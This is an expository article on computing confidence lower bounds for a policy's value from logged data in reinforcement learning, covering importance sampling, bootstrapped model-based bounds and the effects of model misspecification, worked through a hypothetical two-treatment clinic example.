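# Confidence lower bounds on a policy's value from logged data when the model is misspecified

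## Logged data, policy value and what a lower bound promises

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records of decisions that a different rule made. A hospital might use years of treatment records to judge a new treatment protocol, or a website might use a log of the advertisements it showed to judge a new program for choosing them. Testing the new rule directly could cost money or hurt people, so it is useful to have an estimate first. Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Statisticians have worked on much the same problem in medicine for decades, and Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022) remark in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* that the two communities often don't know each other's work.

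High-confidence off-policy evaluation computes a lower bound that the new rule's average performance will reach or exceed with a chosen probability, say 95%. Bounds based only on the logged outcomes tend to need a lot of data. Fitting a model of the environment to the log (a statistical description of how patients respond, for instance) can reduce that need considerably. But if the model's form cannot represent the truth, it introduces an error that remains however long the log grows, and a nominal 95% bound can then be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

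### A clinic with two treatments

For example, a hypothetical clinic sees equal numbers of mild and severe cases of a disease and can give each patient either a standard treatment or a new one.

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of recovery, standard treatment | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of recovery, new treatment | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share to whom doctors give the new treatment | 80% | 20% |

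The standard treatment is better by ten percentage points in each group. The doctors don't know this, and they give the new treatment mostly to mild cases. An analyst has the clinic's log, which records each patient's severity, treatment and whether they recovered. The analyst also knows the 80% and 20% in the last row, but not the recovery probabilities.

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each step, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the clinic, the state is the severity, the action is the treatment, the reward is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, and the process ends after one step. This one-step case is also called a contextual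 bandit. Sepsis care has more steps. Clinicians decide on antibiotics, then on other drugs, then perhaps on a ventilator, and each decision can change the state in which they make the next one.

A trajectory H records one run through the process, which in the clinic means one patient. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, g(H) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy value is the expected return from following the policy, V(π) = E[g(H)].

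Under current practice at the clinic, a mild patient recovers with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 and a severe one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.28, so the value of current practice is the average, 0.55. The value of "new for all" is (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.50, and that of "standard for all" is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60. Switching everybody to the new treatment would therefore mean five fewer recoveries per hundred patients, and switching everybody to the standard treatment would mean five more.

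These values are averages over the clinic's whole population. A lower bound on the value of "new for all", which is 0.50, guarantees nothing about severe patients, only one in five of whom would recover under that policy. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) treats the value from a given starting state as a separate problem, because a clinician may have to choose one protocol for all patients at the same stage of a disease. There are also fewer data on any single starting state than on the whole population.

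### Behaviour policy, evaluation policy and the weights between them

The behaviour policy, π_b, is the rule that produced the log: in the clinic, the doctors' habit of giving the new treatment to 80% of mild and 20% of severe patients. The evaluation policy, π_e, is the rule whose value someone wants to bound without running it. (Part of the literature calls it the target policy.)

The importance weight connects the two. It is the probability of the logged actions under the evaluation policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. If the evaluation policy is "new for all", a mild patient who received the new treatment has weight 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. A severe patient who received it has weight 1 / 0.2 = 5, because doctors gave it to only one severe patient in five, so this patient also represents the other four. Patients who received the standard treatment have weight 0, because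 "new for all" never assigns it. Importance-sampling estimators are based on averages of the weighted outcomes.

Over several steps, the weight is the product of one factor per decision, so it can grow very fast. Ten decisions that each contribute a factor of 5 give a weight of almost ten million.

Large weights are a sign of thin coverage. Coverage is the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that the evaluation policy would reach. The minimum requirement, which Uehara and colleagues call weak positivity, is that the behaviour policy has a nonzero probability of taking every action that the evaluation policy might take in the same state. The clinic meets this requirement for both "new for all" and "standard for all", but its log can still contain few of the cases that matter most to a policy's value. Of 100 logged patients, only about 10 will be severe cases on the new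 treatment, and half of the value of "new for all" depends on them.

### From an estimate to a bound

Suppose the clinic could try "new for all" directly on 100 patients. The expected number of recoveries is 50, but chance alone produces 56 or more in about 14% of such trials. A point estimate doesn't show how far chance could have moved it, so a manager who compared 0.56 with the 0.55 of current practice would switch and make things worse.

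The textbook 95% lower bound allows for sampling error by subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the estimate, or about 0.08 here. With 56 recoveries, the bound is 0.48, which is below 0.55, so the clinic keeps its current practice. The bound would exceed 0.55 only with 63 recoveries or more, which happens in fewer than 1% of trials. A lower bound is needed even more with logged data, because estimates from another policy's log usually vary more than estimates from a direct trial. For this reason, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) argues that estimates without a statement of confidence are not enough to justify deployment.

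The formal definition is short. Choose an error probability δ, such as 0.05. A procedure that turns a dataset into a number L is a lower bound at confidence 1 − δ if

Pr( L ≤ V(π_e) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability here is over datasets, since V(π_e) is fixed and L varies from one log to the next. If a thousand identical clinics each kept a log and computed a 95% bound, at most about fifty of the bounds should exceed the true value. That share, over repeated datasets, is the procedure's error rate. Once a particular clinic has computed 0.48, its bound is either below the true value or above it, and the 95% describes the procedure that produced it. A bound can be valid in this sense without using the data at all. For example, the clinic could roll a twenty-sided die and report 1 if it lands on twenty and 0 otherwise, which for the clinic is a valid 95% lower bound.

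In practice, users compare the bound with a baseline, usually the value of the policy already in place. Thomas and colleagues evaluated a new policy for choosing advertisements in a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user, and the new policy's true value was about 0.086. Two million logged trajectories gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077, just high enough to call the new policy an improvement, though perhaps too small an improvement to justify the change. Another three million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803.

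The definition also covers only one evaluation policy, chosen without looking at the data used to compute the bound. If an analyst tests two candidates on the same log and deploys whichever passes, the chance of a mistake can rise to 2δ, and with many candidates it can rise much further. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, address this by splitting the log. They use one part to pick a single candidate and the rest to test it once.

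### Valid, tight, exact, approximate

A bound is valid if its error rate is at most δ. It is tight if it lies close to the true value, and loose if it lies far below. The bound from the die above is valid, but almost always as loose as a bound can sensibly be.

Published methods can do worse than the die in this respect. In their first paper, Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 trajectories of a standard test problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, to compute 95% lower bounds by four methods. They had scaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. Their own method gave a bound of 0.154 and an older one gave 0.055. The other two gave −129,703 and −5,831,000. All four bounds come from theorems that guarantee validity, but the two negative ones are useless because the scaling already guarantees a lower bound of 0 without any data.

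A tight lower bound is of little use if it is invalid, meaning that it lies above the true value. When Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) compare methods in *Bootstrapping with Models*, they average only the valid bounds, because invalid ones raise the average and make a method that errs often look tight.

An exact bound meets the definition at every sample size if its stated assumptions hold. An approximate bound reaches the chosen error rate δ only as the data grow, and with a small log it may err more often. Its advantage is that it can be tighter with the same amount of data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* illustrates this with a simulation that computes 95% lower bounds on the mean of a skewed distribution, similar in shape to that of importance-weighted returns. It uses samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers and 100,000 repetitions. The exact method never produced a bound above the mean,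 although the definition allowed it to do so in 5% of cases, so its bounds were looser than necessary. A method based on Student's t-test erred in fewer than 5% of cases with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. A version of the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies, stayed near 5% throughout. For other distributions, either approximate method can err more often than δ, and the paper calls algorithms that rely on them "semi-safe".

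An "exact" bound is guaranteed at any sample size, but the guarantee still depends on assumptions about the world, including that the future resembles the past. If next year's patients respond differently, an exact bound computed from this year's log is no longer guaranteed to hold for them.

A clinic also can't check the error rate of its own bound, because it has only one log and doesn't know the true value. Researchers measure error rates in simulators. Hanna and colleagues ran the evaluation policy a million times to estimate its value precisely, then generated 400 separate datasets for one task and 100 for another and counted how often the bound exceeded that value. With 100 datasets, the measured error rate is imprecise, and a method with a true error rate of 5% will often show 3% or 7%.

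### Misspecification and the errors it resembles

A lower bound allows for sampling error, which comes from chance in which patients entered the log and shrinks as more patients are logged. With 100 logged patients, the estimated recovery rate of severe cases on the new treatment is based on about ten people and has a standard error of about 0.13. With 10,000 patients, it is based on about a thousand people, and the standard error falls to about 0.013.

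Poor data coverage is a different problem. If the doctors had never given the new treatment to a severe patient, the log would contain no evidence about the 0.2 in the table, and adding a million patients treated under the same policy would not help. An analyst could conclude only that the value of "new for all" lies between 0.40 (no severe patient recovers) and 0.90 (all do). Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the missing case. A pessimistic assumption keeps the bound from being too high but makes it looser.

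Now suppose the doctors treat exactly as in the table, but nobody records severity. Severity is then an unmeasured confounder, because it affects both which treatment a patient gets and whether the patient recovers but doesn't appear in the data. The recovery rate among patients who received the new treatment differs from the rate if everybody received it, because the patients who received it were mostly mild cases. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes this as a gap between an association in the log and the causal effect of an action, and notes that the observed variables alone are generally not enough to remove it.

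The problem is common in medicine. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) points out that clinicians act on what they see and what patients tell them, and that little of this reaches the electronic record. In sepsis, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also affects whether the patient survives. Neither a model of outcomes nor importance weights can correct for such a factor. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) reports that existing diagnostics miss the resulting bias, which depends on action probabilities that the log doesn't contain.

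A model can be misspecified even when the data have none of these defects. A model is misspecified if the analyst chose it from a class that does not contain the truth. Suppose the clinic's log is complete, including severity, but the analyst fits a model in which recovery depends only on treatment. The model has two recovery probabilities, one per treatment, while the truth has four, one for each combination of severity and treatment. No choice of the two reproduces the table, so the model stays wrong even with unlimited data. A class that contains the true function, such as one with a separate recovery probability for each combination, is called realizable.

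Hanna and colleagues state that as the number of trajectories grows, the gap between a misspecified model's estimate and V(π_e) can settle at a nonzero constant b. This model bias is the value the model predicts with unlimited data minus the true value, so it is positive when the model overestimates. The sampling error around the model's estimate keeps shrinking, so a bound that allows only for sampling error converges to V(π_e) + b instead of V(π_e). A misspecified model can still be unbiased for some policies, because its errors in different states can cancel in the average.

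In real applications, several of these errors tend to occur together. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of guarantees of this general kind, splits the error of a misspecified method into parts due to the wrong class, finite data and coverage. It lists the exact trade-off between them as an open problem.

The clinic example isolates the error that comes from using the wrong model class. The log records every patient's severity, both severity groups received both treatments, and the doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment are known, so with enough patients any remaining error in the model's estimate of the policy's value comes from the model. An analyst whose log lacks the severity column would fit the same two numbers and make the same mistake as one whose model leaves severity out, but the second analyst can use the column to correct the model.

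## Lower bounds from importance sampling, without a model of the environment

Importance sampling estimates the value of an evaluation policy by reweighting the logged returns. The weights depend only on the action probabilities of the evaluation policy and the policy that generated the log, so the analyst does not need a model of how patients respond to treatment. The estimates have high variance, which makes the bounds loose unless the log is long or each trajectory contains few decisions.

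### Why the weighted average is unbiased

The probability of a trajectory H under a policy π is a product. It starts with the probability d₀ of the first state, and each step then contributes the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state:

p_π(H) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The analyst doesn't know d₀ or P. But they are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities, which leaves the importance weight:

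ρ(H) = p_πe(H) / p_πb(H) = ∏ₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

The importance-sampling estimate is the average of the weighted returns ρ(H)·g(H) over the log. Each weighted return has the right expectation, because p_πb cancels:

E[ρ(H) g(H)] = Σ p_πb(H) · [p_πe(H) / p_πb(H)] · g(H) = Σ p_πe(H) · g(H) = V(π_e).

The estimate is therefore unbiased for a log of any length, provided that the analyst knows π_b and that π_b gives some probability to every action π_e might take. Without the second condition, some trajectories are missing from the first sum. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) proves the result for partially observed environments, provided that both policies act only on what the log records.

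In the clinic, the calculation for "new for all" has three parts.

| Logged patients | Share of log | Weight | Recovery rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, new treatment | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Severe, new treatment | 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Standard treatment | 0.5 | 0 | any | 0 |

The contributions add up to the true value, 0.50. A single weighted outcome is 0, 1.25 or 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.87, compared with 0.5 for an outcome in a direct trial. Estimating the value with the same variance therefore takes three times as many logged patients as trial patients. Much of the variance in the weighted outcomes comes from the 2% of patients who had a severe case, received the new treatment and recovered, because each of them counts as five recoveries.

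### Per-decision and self-normalised versions

When a trajectory has several decisions, the whole-trajectory weight multiplies early rewards by factors from later decisions, which can't have influenced those rewards. Per-decision importance sampling leaves those factors out. It sums γᵗ·rₜ·ρₜ over the trajectory, where rₜ is the reward at step t and ρₜ is the product of the factors up to and including step t. The omitted factors have an expectation of one, so the estimate stays unbiased, usually with less variance.

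Thomas compares the two versions in a small grid where an agent has at most 100 moves to reach a goal. He uses 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moves at random to evaluate a better one, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The ordinary weighted returns ranged from about 0 to 68, and the per-decision ones from 0.8 to 1.6. Both averaged 0.900, the correct value.

The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

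V̂ = Σᵢ ρ(Hᵢ) g(Hᵢ) / Σᵢ ρ(Hᵢ).

Most papers call this weighted importance sampling. The average weight approaches one as the log grows, so the estimate converges to V(π_e). The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest logged returns, however large any single weight is. A per-decision version normalises the weights at each step separately. An older version pooled the weights of all steps in one denominator, and Thomas shows that it can converge to the wrong number. For example, if the two policies are identical and there is no discounting, it converges to the policy value divided by the number of steps.

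Whether self-normalisation helps depends on the policy. In the clinic example, the large-sample standard deviation per record barely changes for "new for all", from 0.87 to 0.88, but falls from 1.44 to 0.80 for "standard for all". Under "standard for all", mild patients on the standard treatment have a weight of 5 and 90% of them recover, so the ordinary estimate rises and falls with the number of these patients in the log. Dividing by the total weight removes most of that variation. Under the normal approximation, for a typical 95% lower bound on "standard for all" to exceed 0.55, the value of current practice, the clinic would need about 2,250 records with the ordinary estimate, about 690 with the self-normalised estimate, or about 260 patients in a direct trial.

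### Three ways to build the bound

Concentration inequalities give exact bounds. They limit how far an average of independent variables can stray from its expectation, whatever the shape of the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality is the best known. If every weighted return lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

V(π_e) ≥ X̄ − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where X̄ is the average of the n weighted returns. The bound depends on the largest value that a weighted return could take, even if nothing close to it ever occurs. In the clinic b is 5, so the amount to subtract is 0.61 with 100 records, which is more than the estimate itself.

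An inequality by Maurer and Pontil also uses the sample variance s². Its penalty has two parts, √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) and 7b·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), so the term containing the range b shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The bound can still be too loose when b is extremely large. In the mountain-car test, this inequality gave a lower bound of −129,703. A weighted return there could in theory exceed a billion, though the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316.

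Thomas and colleagues solved this problem by replacing every weighted return above a cut-off c with c, then applying Maurer and Pontil's inequality with c in place of b. This truncation can only lower the expected weighted return, so a lower bound on the truncated expectation is also a lower bound on V(π_e). Lowering c reduces the penalty but discards more of the value. In the mountain-car test, the best cut-off was around 100. The proof requires that c not depend on the data used in the bound, so the method chooses c using one twentieth of the log and computes the bound from the rest. An earlier method by Bottou and colleagues set its cut-off to the fifth-largest weight in the same data it used for the bound, so its bounds are only approximate.

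Student's t-test is simpler but approximate. It applies the textbook bound from the direct trial to the weighted returns, assuming that their average is normally distributed, which the central limit theorem justifies for large n. The t-test is usually cautious because weighted returns tend to have a long upper tail. A log with unusually many large values has a high average, but it also has a high standard deviation, which lowers the bound.

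The bootstrap is also approximate. It recomputes the estimate on many logs resampled from the original and takes the bound from the low end of the results. Thomas and colleagues use 2,000 resamples and a variant that corrects for skew. In his dissertation, Thomas repeated the earlier simulation with a skewed distribution, using a million repetitions and samples as small as five, and the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%. The bootstrap also works for self-normalised estimates, unlike the concentration inequalities above, because a ratio of two sums is not the average of independent terms that those inequalities require.

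The typical 95% bounds below are for "new for all", whose true value is 0.50. They assume that the sample average and variance equal their true values.

| Method | 100 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, range 5 | −0.11 | 0.31 |
| Maurer and Pontil, range 5 | −0.17 | 0.38 |
| Maurer and Pontil, truncated at 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Normal approximation | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Direct trial, normal approximation | 0.42 | 0.47 |

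With 100 records, truncation is the only exact method that gives a bound above zero, the lowest possible value. With 1,000 records, truncating at 1.25 no longer helps, because it lowers the expected average to 0.425 while the penalty for using the full range has become small. At both sizes, the normal approximation gives a tighter bound than any of the exact methods, but without their guarantee.

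### How much data the 2015 experiments needed

The advertising test in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* was hard for its size. The simulator described each user with 31 numbers, and the policy chose between two classes of advertisement at each of 20 steps. When it chose at random, users clicked in about 0.38% of steps, so most trajectories contained no reward. Thomas and colleagues computed bounds from up to about 20 million trajectories and averaged them over ten runs. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22. The truncated bound needed two million trajectories to show an improvement. They considered that amount realistic for a website with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but few clinics could collect as much.

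The dissertation reports a success with less data in a similar advertising task. With 100,000 trajectories, a per-decision estimator and the truncated inequality gave a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's click rate, above the existing policy's observed rate of 0.00432. The new policy's true rate was about 0.00496.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* tested all three kinds of bound inside an algorithm that searches for a better policy. The algorithm uses a fifth of the log to choose a candidate and the rest to check that the candidate's lower bound is at least the initial policy's value. On the mountain-car task, with results averaged over 100 trials, the algorithm never approved a change with 50 trajectories when it used the truncated inequality, but it did with 900. It needed fewer trajectories with the t-test and the fewest with the bootstrap. With 5,000 trajectories, it found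 an optimal policy with all three bounds. When Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm repeatedly, collecting new data with each policy it approved, the bootstrap version could find improvements after as few as 50 trajectories.

These numbers are much smaller than two million, partly because the task was different. The search also favours candidates with high predicted bounds, whereas an analyst evaluating a fixed policy cannot choose the importance weights.

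The algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on the mountain-car task and never on the other two tasks, a grid and an advertising simulator. These results are reassuring about the algorithm but are weak evidence that the approximate bounds hold, because an error counted only if the approved policy was worse than the initial one. A bound can lie well above a policy's true value without causing such an error.

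### Zero has to be the worst return

An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. In the 100-move grid, about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, and a few enormous ones brought the average up to 0.900. A sample of only a few trajectories would probably include none of the enormous ones, so the estimate would be far below the true value. This error is safe for a lower bound as long as returns can't be negative.

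Suppose instead that the clinic scores a recovery as 0 and a failure as −1. The value of "new for all" is then −0.50, which describes the same outcomes as 0.50 on the original scale. A log of ten patients has a 35% chance of containing no severe case on the new treatment. Across logs with no such case, the estimate averages 0.44 on the original scale, a little below the true 0.50, but −0.11 on the new scale, far above the true −0.50. The missing patients would have contributed mostly failures, and importance sampling in effect gives them a return of zero, which is now the best possible score. The t-test is no longer conservative either, because the weighted returns now have their long tail on the low side.

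Thomas and colleagues therefore normalise returns before weighting them. If R₋ and R₊ are the lowest and highest possible returns, the normalised return is (g(H) − R₋) / (R₊ − R₋), which lies between 0 and 1. The truncated inequality requires this or a similar step because its proof assumes that no weighted return is negative.

Normalisation can make the differences between policies very small if the limits are far apart. In the grid, the random policy's average return of −72.4 became 0.836 and the better policy's −2.2 became 0.900, so an improvement of 70 points took up only 6% of the scale. A lower bound on the better policy's value that is loose by 0.07 would fall below the random policy's value.

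Per-decision estimates can be negative even when the normalised return is not, because individual rewards can be negative. Most moves in the grid had a reward of −1, and an estimate could in theory have been as low as −10⁵⁸, which makes such estimates useless for most exact bounds. To prevent this, Thomas subtracts the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting and adds the corresponding constant back afterwards. The estimate then cannot fall below zero, but its distribution becomes almost as skewed as that of ordinary importance sampling.

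Non-negative returns also keep the lower bound valid when coverage fails. If the clinic's doctors had never given the new treatment to a severe patient, the ordinary estimate for "new for all" would converge to 0.40, as though no severe patient would recover. The self-normalised estimate would converge to 0.80, the recovery rate of the mild patients, because dividing by the total weight amounts to assuming that severe patients would recover at the same rate.

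### Self-normalised estimates start from the wrong policy

Even with full coverage, self-normalised estimates are biased in small samples. With a single trajectory, the weights in the numerator and denominator cancel, leaving the unweighted return, which is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's value, V(π_b). Hanna and colleagues describe the estimate as shifting from V(π_b) towards the evaluation policy's value, V(π_e), as trajectories accumulate.

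The self-normalised estimate can shift extremely slowly from the behaviour policy's value to the evaluation policy's. In one of Thomas's grid experiments, these values were about 0.90 and 0.97. One trajectory made up half of the evaluation policy's trajectories but had a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ under the behaviour policy, so it never appeared in the data. After four million logged trajectories, the estimate had moved little from 0.90 towards 0.97.

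In that case the bias was safe because the evaluation policy was better than the behaviour policy. If it is worse, the same bias raises the estimate, and a bootstrap can't correct for trajectories missing from the log. Thomas recommends self-normalised bounds only to users who can accept that the result may be a lower bound on the value of the best behaviour policy instead. That condition is awkward for anyone using the bound to detect a policy that would make things worse.

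Patients on the standard treatment have zero weight under "new for all", so the clinic's estimate uses only patients who received the new treatment. These patients recover with probability 0.68, since most of them are mild cases. The estimate therefore starts too high and falls toward 0.50 as records are added. In the 35% of ten-patient logs without a severe case on the new treatment, it averages 0.80. The bias shrinks quickly, to about 0.006 with 100 records. For "standard for all", the bias has the same size but the opposite sign.

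### When the behaviour policy is itself a model

Advertising software can record its probability of choosing each advertisement, but doctors don't record such probabilities for their treatments. An analyst therefore usually has to estimate π_b from a medical log, and this estimate can be misspecified, just as a model of the environment can.

Suppose the clinic's analyst doesn't know the 80% and 20% treatment probabilities and estimates a single probability of receiving the new treatment for all patients. Half of them received it, so every patient on the new treatment gets a weight of 2, whatever the severity. The estimate for "new for all" then converges to 0.68 instead of 0.50, and the estimate for "standard for all" converges to 0.42 instead of 0.60, which reverses the order of the two policies. With 1,000 records, a typical 95% lower bound for "new for all" is 0.63. This is above both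 the policy's true value and the 0.55 of current practice, so the clinic would switch to the worse treatment believing that the data supported it. A larger log would move the bound closer to 0.68, even further above the true value.

Estimating π_b does not cause this harm if the class of candidate policies contains the true π_b. If the analyst counts treatments separately for mild and severe patients, the estimate converges to 0.50, and its standard deviation per record falls from 0.87 to about 0.77, because the estimated weights correct for chance imbalances in who received which treatment. But the exact inequalities no longer apply directly, because estimating the weights from the whole log makes the weighted returns depend on one another.

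With two severity groups, the analyst can easily estimate the doctors' decision rule by counting. With dozens of measurements, as in an intensive-care record, the analyst has to assume some form for the rule, so importance sampling then depends on a model of the doctors instead of a model of the patients.

### Long horizons and the case for models

Even with the correct probabilities, importance sampling becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. Suppose each patient makes ten visits to the clinic, every visit is an independent draw from the original table, and the return is the share of visits that end in recovery. The value of "new for all" is still 0.50. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.05, the clinic needed 300 patients when each came once, but with ten visits and a single weight per trajectory it needs about 4.4 million. The number rises so much because each visit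 multiplies the mean square of the weight by 3.125, so ten visits multiply it by almost 90,000. Per-decision weights reduce the requirement to about 250,000 patients, which is still far too many for a clinic.

The growth depends on how much the two policies differ. In another of Thomas's grid experiments, importance sampling worked well even though most trajectories lasted the full 100 steps, because both policies nearly always chose the same actions. The method is most useful for checking small changes to the current policy.

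Hanna and colleagues argue that the exact bounds from concentration inequalities need too much data for fields such as robotics, where data are scarce. They say the bootstrap reduces the data needed by about a factor of ten, and they combine it with learned models to reduce it further. Doubly robust estimators are a compromise that uses a model to reduce the variance of importance sampling.

In the ten-visit clinic, a model's advantage comes from assuming that the outcome of a visit depends only on the severity and treatment at that visit, and that earlier treatments don't affect later severity. Each patient then supplies ten separate records, so 30 patients are enough for the same standard error. The assumption is true in this example, but in a real clinic, treatment at one visit could easily change the patient's condition at the next. The estimate from those 30 patients would then be precise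 but possibly wrong.

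## Bootstrapped lower bounds from a learned model

The estimate from those 30 patients uses the direct method, which fits a model of the environment to the log and then computes the evaluation policy's value in that model. To get a lower bound, Hanna and colleagues bootstrap the whole calculation, including the model fitting.

### The direct method

With few states and actions, the analyst can estimate the starting distribution, the rewards and the transition probabilities by counting. The analyst then calculates the policy's value in the fitted model exactly or, in larger models, estimates it by simulating many trajectories and averaging their returns. Neither method uses the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which is convenient for medical logs.

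In the clinic, a complete model consists of the share of severe patients and four recovery probabilities. For "new for all", the estimate is the share of mild patients times their recovery rate on the new treatment, plus the same product for severe patients. This algebraically equals the importance-sampling estimate with treatment probabilities estimated by counting within each severity group, so its standard deviation per record is also about 0.77. A typical 95% lower bound is 0.37 with 100 records and 0.46 with 1,000, compared with 0.36 and 0.45 for importance sampling with known treatment probabilities.

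A model therefore offers almost no advantage in a one-step problem, but it helps in the ten-visit clinic, where 30 patients are enough to give a typical lower bound of 0.43.

Even a correct model can give biased estimates in small samples, because the value is usually a nonlinear function of the estimated probabilities. Suppose a cure takes two successful visits in a row and each visit succeeds with probability 0.5, so the true cure rate is 0.25. An analyst who estimates the success probability from 20 visits and squares the estimate will get 0.2625 on average. This kind of bias disappears as the log grows.

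### Fitting a value function instead

Fitted Q-evaluation is a version of the direct method that skips the transition model. It estimates the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the evaluation policy afterwards. With a fixed number of steps, the method works backwards. It first fits a regression that predicts the last reward from the last state and action. One step earlier, the regression's target is

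y = r + γ Σ π_e(a′ | s′) · Q̂(s′, a′),

the observed reward plus the discounted value that the previous regression predicts for the next state, averaged over the evaluation policy's actions a′. The analyst repeats this back to the first step and averages the final Q̂ over the starting states and the evaluation policy's actions.

Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that if the regression in fitted Q-evaluation can represent any function of state and action, the method gives the same answer as building a model from transition counts and evaluating the policy in it. The two methods also agree for some linear models. For other function classes, fitted Q-evaluation can fail even when the class contains the true Q-function.

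Repeated regression on bootstrapped targets can diverge even when the function class contains the true value function. In a two-state example with no rewards, the true value of both states is 0. The first state always leads to the second, which leads back to itself, and the log contains the two transitions equally often. The function class assigns value θ to the first state and 2θ to the second, so it contains the true values at θ = 0. With discount factor γ, both regression targets are 2γθ, and least squares returns a new θ that is 1.2γ times the old one. If γ = 0.9, each round multiplies θ by 1.08, so any nonzero starting estimate grows in magnitude without bound, however much data the log contains.

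In *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) attribute this to the regression minimising error over the states in the log, which the evaluation policy visits in different proportions. Most convergence proofs exclude such cases by assuming Bellman completeness, which means the function class also contains every target function the regressions could produce. Adding functions to a class can break this property, because the class must then also contain the targets they generate.

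Van der Laan and Kallus instead reweight the regressions towards the states and actions that the evaluation policy would reach, which restores convergence for a broad range of function classes. The limit can still be wrong if the class doesn't contain the true Q-function. With their default weighting, they show that the limit's error is at most 1/(1 − √γ) times the error of the best function in the class, a factor of about 200 when γ is 0.99.

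### Resample, refit, re-evaluate

The model-based bootstrap of Hanna and colleagues has five steps:

1. Draw n trajectories at random from the log of n trajectories, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the model to this resampled log.
3. Compute the evaluation policy's value in the fitted model.
4. Repeat the first three steps B times.
5. Sort the B estimates and take the one in position δB, counting from the lowest.

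With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 resamples, the bound is the hundredth-smallest estimate. The reasoning is that a resampled log differs from the original log in roughly the way that the original differs from the population. The spread of the refitted estimates should therefore approximate the spread the clinic would see if it could collect its log repeatedly.

Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, use a slightly different last step. They subtract the original estimate from each refitted one, find the upper quantile of these differences, and subtract that quantile from the original estimate. The two bounds coincide when the refitted estimates are symmetric around the original and differ when they are off-centre.

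The two-visit cure is such a case. If 10 of the 20 visits succeeded, the original estimate is 0.25, and the refitted estimates average 0.2625, which is 0.0125 higher. The original estimate exceeds the true value by the same amount on average. Subtracting the differences lowers the bound by 0.0125, which corrects the bias, but the sorted-list version raises the bound by 0.0125.

Neither version can correct for patients missing from the log. If a small log has no severe patient on the new treatment, none of the 2,000 resampled logs will have one, and the spread of the estimates will not reflect the missing data. With a single trajectory, every resample is identical and the interval shrinks to a point. Bootstrap intervals therefore tend to be too narrow when data are scarce.

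Kostrikov and Nachum measured how often the intervals covered the true value on Frozen Lake, a small grid task with random movements, using 200 separate logs for each setting. Coverage was close to the intended level when the logs were large, but far too low with fewer than 50 episodes. They then added two copies of every record, one with the reward raised by a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation and one with it lowered by the same amount. This increases the variance of the rewards by only about 4%, but it introduces variation even where a state and action occur only once. Coverage then came close to the intended level, usually slightly above it. The size of the shift is a matter of judgement, and a larger one makes the bound looser.

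### Whole trajectories or single transitions

Steps from the same trajectory are usually dependent, although a model of transitions treats each step as a separate record. Kostrikov and Nachum likewise resample single steps in their theory, where they assume that the log consists of independent transitions. Jiang and Xie describe this assumption as a standard simplification.

Suppose that in the ten-visit clinic a patient's severity never changes. A log of 30 patients contains 300 visits but only 30 independent observations of severity. The true standard error of the estimate for "new for all" is about 0.068. Resampling single visits treats the 300 severities as independent and gives about 0.044, so a nominal 95% lower bound would exceed the true value in about 14% of logs. Resampling whole patients keeps each patient's visits together and gives about the right standard error.

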